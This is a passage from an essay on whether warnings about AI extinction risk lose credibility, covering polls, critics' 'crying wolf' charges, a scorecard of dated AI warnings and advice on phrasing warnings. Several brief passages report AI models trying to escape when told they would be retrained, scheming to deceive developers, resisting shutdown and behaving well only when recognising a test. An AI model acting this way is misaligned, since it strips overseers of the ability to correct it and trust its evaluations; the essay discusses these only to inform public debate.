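Sunstein warned that his comparison had only two data points, and the five campaigns here are not much better. Price and the five features in the table make six possible causes. Even if each were a simple yes or no, they could combine in 64 ways, and five campaigns can show at most five of those combinations. Price fits most of the policy results, but anyone who already knows the results can usually find some factor that fits. Comparisons within a case, such as Europe against the United States on ozone, are more convincing because they hold the warning constant.

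The campaigns also affected each other. Stephen Schneider took part in the disputes over both nuclear winter and climate change, Monbiot came to support nuclear power partly because he feared climate change, and critics cited Y2K to argue against warnings about greenhouse gases and genetically modified food. If ridicule of one campaign lowers trust in the others, comparing them will understate the damage.

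The hardest problem to fix is that the sample includes only campaigns people remember. A group that exaggerated, lost its audience within a year and disbanded would have left no treaty or polls, and probably no historian would have studied it. The sample therefore leaves out the groups that overstatement may have harmed most. It also leaves out careful warnings that nobody noticed. Without them, it is impossible to tell how much of the remembered campaigns' influence came from simplifying.

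## Are warnings about AI already losing credibility?

Polls show no sign that Americans are taking warnings about AI less seriously. Since 2023, concern that AI could end humanity has risen among liberals and held steady among conservatives. But pollsters have rarely asked whether people trust those who give the warnings, and most of the dates given in the direst forecasts have not yet arrived.

### What people are warning of

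On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He accused it and its rival OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". They mainly fear that companies will build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, before anyone knows how to make its aims match human ones. Such an AI might kill people who stood in the way of its aims.

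Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on aligning AI with human aims, confirmed that he and his colleagues believed this. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Others have given similar figures.

| Who gave the estimate | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, in a 2023 survey | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) | None |
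| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | 10% to 20% | 30 years, as he put it in 2024 |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | Ten years |
| Scott Alexander, psychiatrist and blogger | 20% to 33% | None |

These people were not all estimating the same thing. The survey of researchers, which Kestin and Soares describe in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), covered permanent loss of human power as well as extinction.

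Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic, attacks the scenario in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He links its doomsday to 2027, which was about six weeks away when he wrote, because the forecasters had called that the most likely year. They meant the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) to arrive, and their median estimates were later. Readers who remember only the title could make the same mistake, much as some people took the IPCC's 2030 target for the date of a catastrophe.

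### The charge of crying wolf

Critics were calling AI a false alarm well before Coxon resigned. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of CSIS, a Washington think tank, described it as "the latest in a series of panics". One of his examples was a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. He countered that Covid-19 had killed 7 million, but that figure counts only confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021 alone, so the warning was closer to the truth than he suggested.

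Coxon's post brought more comparisons. David Strom, a columnist on the conservative website HotAir, called the AI alarm Y2K, climate change and Covid "rolled up into one package" in a headline of 16 September (Strom, 2026). His column was mostly about motives. He suspected that somebody had planned the panic to bring in regulation, though he admitted there was "no direct proof". A few hours later, in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (Strom, 2026), he accepted that AI posed real dangers, including cyberattacks and economic harm.

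An editorial in Issues & Insights, *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), grouped Coxon with Paul Ehrlich and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. It presented a 2018 post by Thunberg as her own forecast that climate change would wipe out humanity, but she was repeating a warning she attributed to a top climate scientist. Leaving out that attribution made the warning look worse than it was, as shortening Schneider's quotation had done.

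In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026), the political scientist John Mueller recalls Hans Morgenthau, a scholar of international relations who declared in 1979 that nuclear war was coming and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller thinks this certainty damaged Morgenthau's credibility as the years passed. Mueller finds today's alarmists "more cagey", because people who gave a 10% chance of extinction can say after a quiet decade that they were "90 percent right".

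Suppose a listener thinks Hubinger's 10% estimate of the risk that humanity won't survive the decade is as likely to be correct as a sceptic's 0.1%. The chance of survival is 0.9 on Hubinger's figure and 0.999 on the sceptic's. If humanity survives the decade, the listener's confidence in Hubinger's estimate should fall from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999), or 47%. Survival alone would barely test the estimate, so the listener needs other evidence, such as whether AI systems evade the controls that companies put on them.

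Mueller approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial which argued that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If such restraint helped prevent nuclear war, then some of the prophets he mocks were warning of a real danger.

Other critics accept part of the warning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended Coxon against false stories about his career and took his post as good evidence of what staff at the companies think, but doubted that they know much about how a machine could kill everyone. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he argued that a decade of doomsday talk had made things worse by drawing investors to the AI companies and concentrating power in them. Marcus thinks people who warn of extinction are very good at getting publicity and money, so he is not describing a credibility cost. He objects that their success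 comes at the expense of work on harms that AI is already causing.

Ioan Marc Jones, writing for the British campaign Pull the Plug, called the warnings "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism" and argued in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) that executives raise alarms to show how powerful their products are. Anthropic did go public six weeks later, but a company that wanted to impress investors would hardly have a senior researcher announce that it had no plan for its most dangerous product. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had also asked the American government to support "deliberately pacing" the technology.

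Jones thinks the public is increasingly unsure what to believe, but he gives no evidence of a change. Several of the failed predictions he cites were promises rather than warnings, such as Bill Gates's claim in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years. They are a good reason to doubt technology executives' timelines, but a weaker reason to doubt people like Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak freely. Jones still calls the threat "very real", citing the risk that AI could build biological weapons or attack infrastructure.

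In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), the science writer Philip Ball said that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong. A commentator for Fortune (2026) took Coxon seriously but thought his post offered no proof and nothing specific for regulators to act on.

### What the defenders reply

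Defenders of the warnings ask which forecasts have failed. Critics seldom quote one that named a date, and more often cite calls for regulation. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Neither text gave a date for a disaster, and asking for regulation is not the same as forecasting a catastrophe.

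They also argue that AI differs from earlier panics because experts are among those raising the alarm. When people feared in 2008 that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, physicists explained why this could not happen. Y2K is also a poor comparison, because programmers knew how to repair two-digit dates, while researchers do not agree on any method for controlling a superintelligence.

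Some advocates proposed rules that weaken this defence. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy group, recommended strict controls on models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations. Companies had already released models of that size, and none has caused a catastrophe. Techdirt's *2024* lists such proposals, along with the 80% probability of doom given by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, as part of a panic that provoked a backlash. People who remember the low threshold have a reason to doubt the next threshold, even though the first was not a failed forecast.

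In June 2023, about a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction, some people who feared extinction from AI argued that the campaign might have succeeded too early and could provoke a backlash. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, they reasoned, by 2028 the public would have seen many benefits, some ordinary harms and no catastrophe, and the politicians who had endorsed the warnings would look silly just as the danger became acute. Others replied that AI would keep making impressive progress, so people would continue to take the risk seriously.

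More than three years later, the second group has been closer to the truth. There was a backlash of sorts in February 2025, when the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. But his government opposed regulation in general and would probably have taken that position anyway. In September 2026 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post. The people who feared embarrassment chose 2028 as their example, so it is too early to settle the question.

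### Six warnings whose dates have passed

Some public warnings about AI did name a date, or at least a period, and that period has ended.

| Warning | Period ended | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019: people could use its text generator GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it would hold back the full version and review the policy in six months | Late 2019 | OpenAI released the full version in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse | Not borne out for GPT-2 |
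| Elon Musk, November 2014: a risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most | November 2024 | No disaster of the kind he implied | Not borne out, though vague |
| Gary Marcus, December 2022: 2023 would bring the first death publicly tied to a chatbot | End of 2023 | In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported a man's suicide after weeks of conversation with one | Borne out |
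| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, July 2023: within two to three years, AI could enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks | July 2026 | Companies could no longer rule out that their models would help, but no such attack is known | Partly borne out |
| World Economic Forum, January 2024: false information, partly made with AI, was the most severe global risk of the next two years and could disrupt elections | January 2026 | Researchers found little sign that AI fakes changed the results of the 2024 elections | Overstated |
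| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, January 2024: AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years | January 2026 | Attackers used AI agents to do most of the work of breaking into organisations | Borne out |

GPT-2 became the standard example of a false alarm because many newspapers reported that OpenAI thought it too dangerous to release. The company had only delayed the full version, releasing larger versions in stages while it watched for abuse. OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse but several years early, since propagandists and spammers did take up later, better models. Musk was bolder, insisting that his warning was "not a case of crying wolf about something I don't understand".

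Amodei's warning is hard to judge because it was about what AI could do if nobody added safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training make biological weapons. Outsiders can't tell whether such safeguards have prevented an attack or whether nobody capable of one has tried, which is another example of the preparedness paradox.

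The warning about cyberattacks has held up best. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations with little human help. A year later the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks by people using AI agents. It added that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

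Two of the six warnings came true, one came partly true, and three failed or were overstated. Six is too few to give a reliable rate, and someone hostile or friendly to such warnings could choose a different list. But both warnings that came true described a specific harm that was already close, while Musk's, which came closest to predicting catastrophe, was the vaguest. None of the six predicted human extinction, so they provide little evidence about the claim that Coxon made famous.

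### What Americans tell pollsters

The polling firm YouGov has asked Americans several times since 2023 how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. In November 2023, 43% chose one of the two most worried answers (YouGov, 2023). Concern rose again during 2025 (YouGov, 2025). By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of concerned liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of concerned conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

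The gap between liberals and conservatives over AI looks like the early stages of the split over climate change, except that Republicans increasingly dismissed climate warnings, while conservatives are about as worried about AI as they were three years ago. The warnings have failed to persuade more conservatives but have not lost support among them. Liberals may also be reacting to a Republican government that favours the industry, so their growing concern need not mean that they trust the warnings more.

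Who gives the warning seems to matter. In summer 2026, Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, told Americans that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Yet people supported the six policies in the test, such as a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. If that is generally true, people could stop believing warnings of extinction without support for regulation falling much.

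The overall level of worry depends heavily on the question.

| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

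The concern question gets the highest figure, probably because a person who thinks extinction has a 2% chance can be very concerned about it without expecting it. Few people seem to act on the belief. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 85% of the chatbot users in the Yahoo News poll found them helpful. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), only 6% of 3,008 registered voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. That poll came three months before Coxon resigned, and nobody seems to have repeated it since.

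Unfulfilled warnings have not visibly reduced public concern about AI. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The rise came in the year of the open letters, but also just after ChatGPT gave millions of people their first experience of a capable chatbot. A poll by Bentley University and Gallup, reported by Semafor, found that attitudes improved for two years and then worsened, and that nearly four in ten adults now believe AI does more harm than good.

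Attention to the warnings has also grown. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that "the world is in peril", his post drew about a million views in two days. Coxon's drew more than 100 million within days. If earlier warnings had used up the public's patience, Coxon's should have attracted less interest. But Lichtenberg, in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), thinks the public was readier to listen because it had turned against data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true or false claims, so the number of views doesn't show that people trusted Coxon more than Sharma.

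The closest available measure of credibility is trust in AI companies, which is low. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. The leaders both warn about AI and sell it, so the distrust could come from exaggerated warnings, exaggerated promises or a general dislike of rich executives. The poll did not measure trust in independent scientists or campaigners. An earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that Americans would rather have scientific organisations and government agencies than companies decide how to develop advanced AI.

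The same Quinnipiac poll should give Marcus some reassurance. Asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Talk of extinction has evidently not made most people forget more ordinary dangers.

### The elections of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but mainly on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The AI policy publication *Transformer* judged that AI, as an issue, had decided few contests outside some local races. It also found that industry-funded campaign groups had done poorly, while groups favouring safety rules had done well.

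Voters were clearest about data centres. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on them in ten states, and opponents won nearly all of them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lichtenberg cites, 77% of respondents worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. People who think the extinction warnings are nonsense can still object to a higher bill, so these votes are poor evidence that voters believed Coxon. They do suggest that politicians had little to fear from criticising the industry. If the warnings had become an embarrassment, as some people predicted in 2023, candidates who repeated them would have given their opponents an obvious line of attack.

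### An audience at Harvard

Greg Kestin and Nate Soares tested how listeners respond to a very alarming message. On 11 March 2026 Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Audience members estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before and after the event, assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

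Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 left it unchanged. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%. The largest shift was among the 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimates while none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

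A title predicting everyone's death did not make these listeners dismiss the argument. But they had chosen to come and were already worried before Soares spoke. Their median before the talk was ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, though the question put to the researchers did not assume that companies would be unimpeded. About half of the 180 people in the room are missing from the results. Forty answered only the first survey, and if they included the least impressed listeners, the reported shift is too large. Some of those who stayed may have felt pressure to agree with Soares, who was one of the study's two researchers, although the answers were anonymous.

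The survey also measured belief rather than trust, and did so within about an hour. It can't show whether the newcomers who left with higher estimates will feel misled if the next ten years pass quietly, and Kestin and Soares did not survey them again.

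## What should people who warn about AI do differently?

People who warn about AI should state the danger as strongly as they believe it, give its probability and conditions in the same sentence, and correct mistakes quickly. Experiments support giving numbers instead of words such as "unlikely". Most of the other advice rests on what happened to one or two campaigns, and advocates disagree about whether caution is worth the attention it loses.

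### The case for blunt warnings

Some advocates think hedged warnings can't produce urgent political action. In an online discussion of the "crying wolf" charge, one argued that everyday politics doesn't use the language of uncertainty that AI researchers prefer, and that overconfidence damages credibility only with technical experts, while the people who now matter are the public and policymakers. Another participant, who put the chance of doom at about 90%, said so openly because many people seemed willing to accept a 10% risk and very few would accept 90%. This person expects to be accused of crying wolf if humanity survives, and is willing to accept that.

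Nate Soares, whose talk at Harvard raised his listeners' estimates, makes a fuller case in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI bill, to say that its purpose was to prevent extinction. Their bill mostly required companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened it and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that an even milder bill might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had seen the bill as an ordinary attempt to protect big companies from competition, because nobody who feared extinction would ask for annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

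His other evidence is the response to his book. Of seven national security professionals he approached for an endorsement, five praised it strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public.

The campaign group ControlAI has better evidence because it counted signatures. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the British parliamentarians she met signed a statement acknowledging the risk of extinction, though people had told the group at the start that no lawmaker would support such strong wording. lgonza (2026) reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that the total reached 125 in sixteen months, about 94 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that also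 asked parliamentarians to back a specific position but relied on pressure from constituents, gained about 45 a year. The comparison comes from volunteers who work with ControlAI, and nobody tried a more cautious pitch on a similar group of lawmakers.

The statement is also more carefully worded than a slogan. It attributes the concern about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives, mentions the benefits of specialised AI and gives no date. Only the claim that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security" is unqualified. ControlAI's success is therefore good evidence that lawmakers will listen to a direct warning, but weak evidence that overstating the warning would help.

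### The case against overstatement

Advocates on the other side fear that opponents will use careless claims against them. In the same online discussion, a researcher complained about a popular social media account's post on an experiment. The researchers who ran the experiment had told an AI model that they would retrain it to behave badly, and the model sometimes tried to escape. The post implied that they had caught it trying to escape in ordinary use. A defender replied that the post was almost a direct quotation and that every short summary drops context. But the post left out the condition under which the model misbehaved, and an opponent could discredit the post by pointing that out.

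AI campaigners depend on experts more than opponents of genetically modified crops did. Those opponents lost scientists' support but kept the laws restricting the crops, which gives some support to the claim that experts' opinions no longer matter. García Martínez found that when an unknown campaigner says only that "AI poses an extinction risk", a parliamentarian asks how, and the campaigner has to prove it. So she hands over the 2023 statement and lets the parliamentarian read the list of signatories. If researchers like Geoffrey Hinton came to find the campaign embarrassing, she would lose her most persuasive document.

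Much of the dispute comes from confusing bluntness with overstatement. Soares asks people to say what they believe. Someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone can say so bluntly, but someone who puts the chance at 10% would be overstating it by saying the same thing. Even a sincere estimate can go beyond the evidence. The median estimate among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%, so a speaker who says 90% should add that most experts put the chance far lower.

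### Use a number instead of "unlikely"

The IPCC tells its authors to call an outcome "unlikely" if its chance is below about a third. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, tested such words in eight experiments on 4,150 people in the United Kingdom. In one, people took "unlikely" to mean a chance of about 19% and "a small probability" to mean about 15%. But when people chose a reason to complete a flood forecast, 91% of those who read "unlikely" picked a reason why the flood would not happen, compared with 43% of those who read "a small probability".

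Another experiment gave 802 people one of four versions of an IPCC forecast about warming of 3°C.

| Wording | Scientists out of 100 who agree, by readers' estimate | Readers who thought about the warming happening | Average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
| There is a small probability that it will reach 3°C | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will reach 3°C | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
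| It is likely that it will not reach 3°C | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

Readers who saw the number thought that about 20 more scientists in every hundred agreed than readers who saw "unlikely" did. The number did no better than "a small probability", and the differences in concern were small enough to be due to chance. On this evidence, numbers make a warning look better founded without making it more frightening. The wording mattered less when a forecast went beyond what people already expected, so it may matter less in warnings of extinction.

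Wording can also affect how people react after a warning fails. In earlier experiments, Juanchich (2020) found that people trusted phrases like "a small probability" more than "unlikely", and that after making a wrong decision they blamed the forecasters less if the forecast had used such a phrase. This comes close to measuring a credibility cost directly, though participants also found negative phrases like "unlikely" more useful for deciding.

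Juanchich and colleagues point out that admitting uncertainty made speakers seem incompetent in some studies and raised trust in others. Petersen and colleagues (2021) found that telling people openly about the drawbacks of Covid-19 vaccines increased their trust in the message but made them less willing to be vaccinated. AI advocates face the same trade-off if they need to win a vote next month and still have people listen to them in ten years.

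A warning stated as a probability can still alarm people. The public was alarmed when Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that AI researchers may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but nobody would board a plane with that risk of crashing. Hubinger's number intensified the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that probabilities bore people.

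### Label the worst case and state the condition

A probability of "doom" is of little use if listeners don't know what "doom" means. Axios notes that it can mean terrorists with AI-designed weapons or machines that escape human control. Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is not the same as extinction. Warnings should name the outcome and say when it is the worst case. Climate scientists who let people mistake RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, for the expected future had to concede to their opponents that it wasn't.

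Giving the best case as well as the worst seems to increase trust. Howe and colleagues (2019) showed Americans forecasts of sea-level rise. Trust in the scientists rose when the forecast included both cases, but not when it included only the worst. The gain vanished when the scientists added that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. People who warn about AI usually can't honestly leave out such a caveat, so they should not count on the same gain.

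Dates cause the most trouble in warnings about AI. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner offers AI safety advocates five lessons, the first of which is "We built a cliff that wasn't there". The 1.5°C warming target focused minds and gave advocates something to hold governments to, but many people came to see it as the edge of a cliff. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. The campaigner sees the same risk in arguments about which year AI will match human ability.

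Stating the condition under which a disaster would happen can serve much of the purpose of giving a date. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment" he expects people to lose control of it permanently. A year without disaster can't refute this warning, because it applies only once somebody builds superintelligence.

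Stating conditions also helps speakers avoid overstating their own views. The chance that superintelligence kills everyone by a given year is the chance that it has been built by then, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone once built. Suppose an advocate thinks there is a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2030, an 80% chance by 2050, and a 10% chance of extinction if it arrives. The risk of extinction is then 3% by 2030 and 8% by 2050. If the advocate leaves out the condition and tells a reporter there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, that figure is more than three times the advocate's own estimate.

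A warning that states a condition but no date can become impossible to disprove. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, has repeatedly refused to give dates, and critics can reasonably ask how they would learn if he were wrong. He could answer them by naming events that would change his mind.

### Say what success would look like

Advocates can weaken the preparedness paradox by describing, before a law passes, what results to expect if it works. Ozone scientists did something like this in 1994, when they predicted the year chlorine in the lower atmosphere would peak. Y2K officials had no comparable measure, and the public judged them by the absence of disaster.

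An advocate who warns about AI might predict that if a law requires outside testing, testers will find and fix a certain kind of dangerous behaviour before release, and publish how often they do so. If testers find no such behaviour for five years, either it is rare or the tests are poor, and people can argue about which. Nobody seems to have tested whether such predictions protect a campaign's reputation.

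It also helps to say in advance what would show a warning to be wrong. One defender of the AI warnings has written that if no AI capable of overpowering humanity appears within ten years, it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf. Few campaigners in the older cases set themselves such a test. A public record of forecasts would hold others to the same standard and protect careful forecasters from premature criticism. Hinton predicted in 2023 that AI would surpass people within 5 to 20 years, and critics soon accused him of a false alarm, though his forecast could not be proved wrong before 2043.

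### Greenpeace's apology over the Brent Spar

In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a floating oil store in the North Sea, in the Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied it, motorists across Europe boycotted Shell, and the company abandoned the plan on 20 June. *Greenpeace's Brent Spar apology* (Schoon, 1995) describes a sampling error that came to light eleven weeks later. Greenpeace had claimed that the tanks might still hold more than 5,000 tons of oil, while Shell said that they held about 100 tons of sludge. The activists had lowered containers down the vent pipes without allowing for the pipes' length, and had probably collected oil trapped inside the pipes.

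Greenpeace discovered the error while corresponding with the Norwegian company that Shell had hired to check the tanks. Peter Melchett, who ran Greenpeace in Britain, then wrote to Shell to withdraw the figure and apologise, but he maintained that the scientific case for dumping was fundamentally flawed. Oil & Gas Journal printed his letter in *Greenpeace* (1995).

Greenpeace's apology brought both credit and ridicule. The energy minister called the whole campaign misleading and said the media had been "conned". The Independent's *Better to blunder than to lie* contrasted Greenpeace with governments, which seldom admit mistakes, but warned that people would stop taking the group seriously if it was not more careful. Melchett had apologised for only one number, but some newspapers reported his letter as an apology for the entire campaign, according to *Brent Spar Campaign Vindicated By Public*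 (1996) in the activist magazine Squall.

Public support for Greenpeace's campaign survived. Squall reported a telephone poll of 1,000 people in January 1996, in which almost 74% of those who knew of the dispute wanted Greenpeace to keep campaigning against dumping. In the same poll, 57% opposed sinking the Brent Spar and 32% favoured it. An earlier poll had found 71% against Shell's plan, so opposition may have fallen, but the polls used different questions. In 1998 the governments of the region banned the dumping of oil installations at sea.

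Karsten Smid of Greenpeace Germany says in DW's *Brent Spar Revisited, 10 Years On* (2005) that Greenpeace's credibility with the public suffered badly. Greenpeace then set up a research department and required measurements from two independent laboratories before publishing a figure. Greenpeace's later history, *Brent Spar* (2016), omits both the mistake and the apology.

The apology doesn't fully explain why the campaign survived. Löfstedt and Renn (1997), in *The Brent Spar Controversy*, argue that Shell and the British government had themselves seemed untrustworthy. Greenpeace also didn't much need the false figure. Huxham and Sumner (1999), in *Emotion, Science and Rationality*, interviewed people on both sides, and none thought that sinking this one structure would have done much harm. One Greenpeace staff member said that the immediate damage "was never the point", and the group's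 real concern was that the sinking would set a precedent for other waste.

That supports Soares on one point, which is that a campaign is safer when it argues from its real reason. If it argues from another reason and opponents disprove it, they will claim to have disproved the campaign's whole case.

### State the benefits forgone

The largest omission in the campaign against nuclear power was the harm from the coal burned instead. An AI campaign that asks for a long pause will make a similar omission if it never mentions the medicines and discoveries the pause would delay. The climate campaigner in *Notes from the other existential risk* thinks AI's benefits make restraint much harder to argue for than it was with oil and coal, which nobody claimed would cure cancer.

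People who warn about AI may gain some trust by also naming its benefits. Steijaert and colleagues (2021) found that readers saw scientists who presented both sides as less biased, and then trusted them more. Naming the benefits also lets a campaign make narrower demands. Lawmakers can sign ControlAI's statement without opposing specialised AI for science and medicine, because it separates such systems from superintelligence.

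### Four more lessons from the climate movement

The climate campaigner also regrets that the movement treated adaptation as surrender. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people could adapt "a kind of laziness", and preparations for floods and heat started late. Researchers at GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, argue that governments can't rely on controlling AI development as the number of developers grows, so societies also need to adapt. Preparations such as stronger cyber defences also protect the credibility of warnings, because they are useful whenever the worst danger arrives.

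The third lesson is only that a country's position can change. China refused binding emissions targets for years but now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels, though its emissions are still the largest in the world. The campaigner suspects that AI companies use the idea of an unstoppable Chinese rival to avoid rules at home.

The fourth is that facts and fear did not persuade people, and that talk of doom often left them in denial or feeling helpless. The campaigner cites a survey by Anthropic in which 64% of people worried about losing jobs to AI and 27% about AI escaping control. This is one person's experience, and it conflicts with ControlAI's results and with the attention Coxon received. Advocates who followed it too closely would also repeat Greenpeace's mistake, because someone who fears extinction but talks only about jobs is campaigning on a reason that isn't their own. It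 would be more honest to work with people who are worried about jobs and let them speak for themselves.

Finally, the campaigner doubts that a crisis will persuade people by itself. Hurricane Sandy and the 2022 floods in Pakistan did not change climate policy in proportion to the danger, because no movement was strong enough to use them. After the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, some people soon responded that it was only a test with OpenAI's safeguards switched off. If advocates had published the test conditions themselves, critics would have had less to reveal.

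### Two ways in which AI differs

In most of the older campaigns, the companies that made a product denied the danger, as DuPont and Shell did until the pressure or the evidence became too strong. Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from its makers. This gives the warnings authority but also makes them look suspicious, and many people took Hubinger's post for a publicity stunt ahead of Anthropic's share sale.

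García Martínez answers such suspicions by pointing to Hinton, who left Google, and to employees who risked millions of dollars in shares by speaking out. That is the right kind of evidence, because these people gave up or risked something to warn others. In 1990s polls cited by Huxham and Sumner, the British public trusted scientists who worked for environmental groups more than those in industry, and government scientists least. Company staff who warn about AI should therefore state what they stand to gain, and campaigners should rely mainly on people with no commercial interest in the matter.

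The other difference is that the worst danger from AI may show few signs beforehand. Scientists at Halley Station recorded ozone loss for years before anyone was seriously harmed, and the planet warms a little each decade. A superintelligence that could deceive people might show no clear sign of trouble until it was too late to act. The public would have no series of small disasters to learn from, and could infer little about the risk from quiet years.

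Researchers can partly replace the missing feedback by testing for earlier signs, such as whether models deceive their overseers or resist being shut down. García Martínez tells lawmakers about an experiment that tested whether models would scheme to reach a goal they had been given, for example by deceiving their developers. Advocates could forecast the results of such tests a year ahead and build a record that outsiders can check. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would make that record unreliable, so advocates would also have to forecast how good the tests will be.

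### One warning, rewritten

Take an invented slogan of a common kind: "AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. Shut it down now." It treats a possible outcome as certain and gives a date that will soon pass. It also doesn't say which AI it means, so it seems to condemn software that helps doctors read scans. A speaker who believes the risk is one in ten could say this instead:

> AI companies are trying to build machines that outthink us, and nobody has shown how to control one. If they build one before somebody shows how, there is about a one in ten chance that it kills everyone. You wouldn't board a plane with those odds. They could succeed in three years or in thirty, so governments should ban such machines now, until independent experts agree that they are safe. A ban would make some sick people wait longer for new medicines, and we think that is worth it.

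This warning takes a little over half a minute to say. Its first two sentences take about fifteen seconds, so they would have fitted into the television spots Schneider complained about. They include the condition and the probability, and they give the probability in the same sentence as the danger. Opponents easily cut Schneider's final sentence because it stood by itself. They could still cut this warning, but they would have to break a sentence in the middle.

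If nobody has built such a machine by 2031, the slogan will be false, but the longer warning will still stand because it allowed for thirty years. If somebody has built one and nothing terrible has happened, the speaker should say so and lower the estimate only a little, since a one in ten risk usually passes without harm. If governments have imposed the ban, critics will point to the quiet years and call the warning a false alarm, so the speaker will need to have already published a description of what success would look like.

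The rewritten version might also reach fewer people. Rode and Fischbeck found that forecasts of catastrophe were less visible online when they mentioned uncertainty. The plane comparison now has to convey the urgency that the date did, and it may not be enough.

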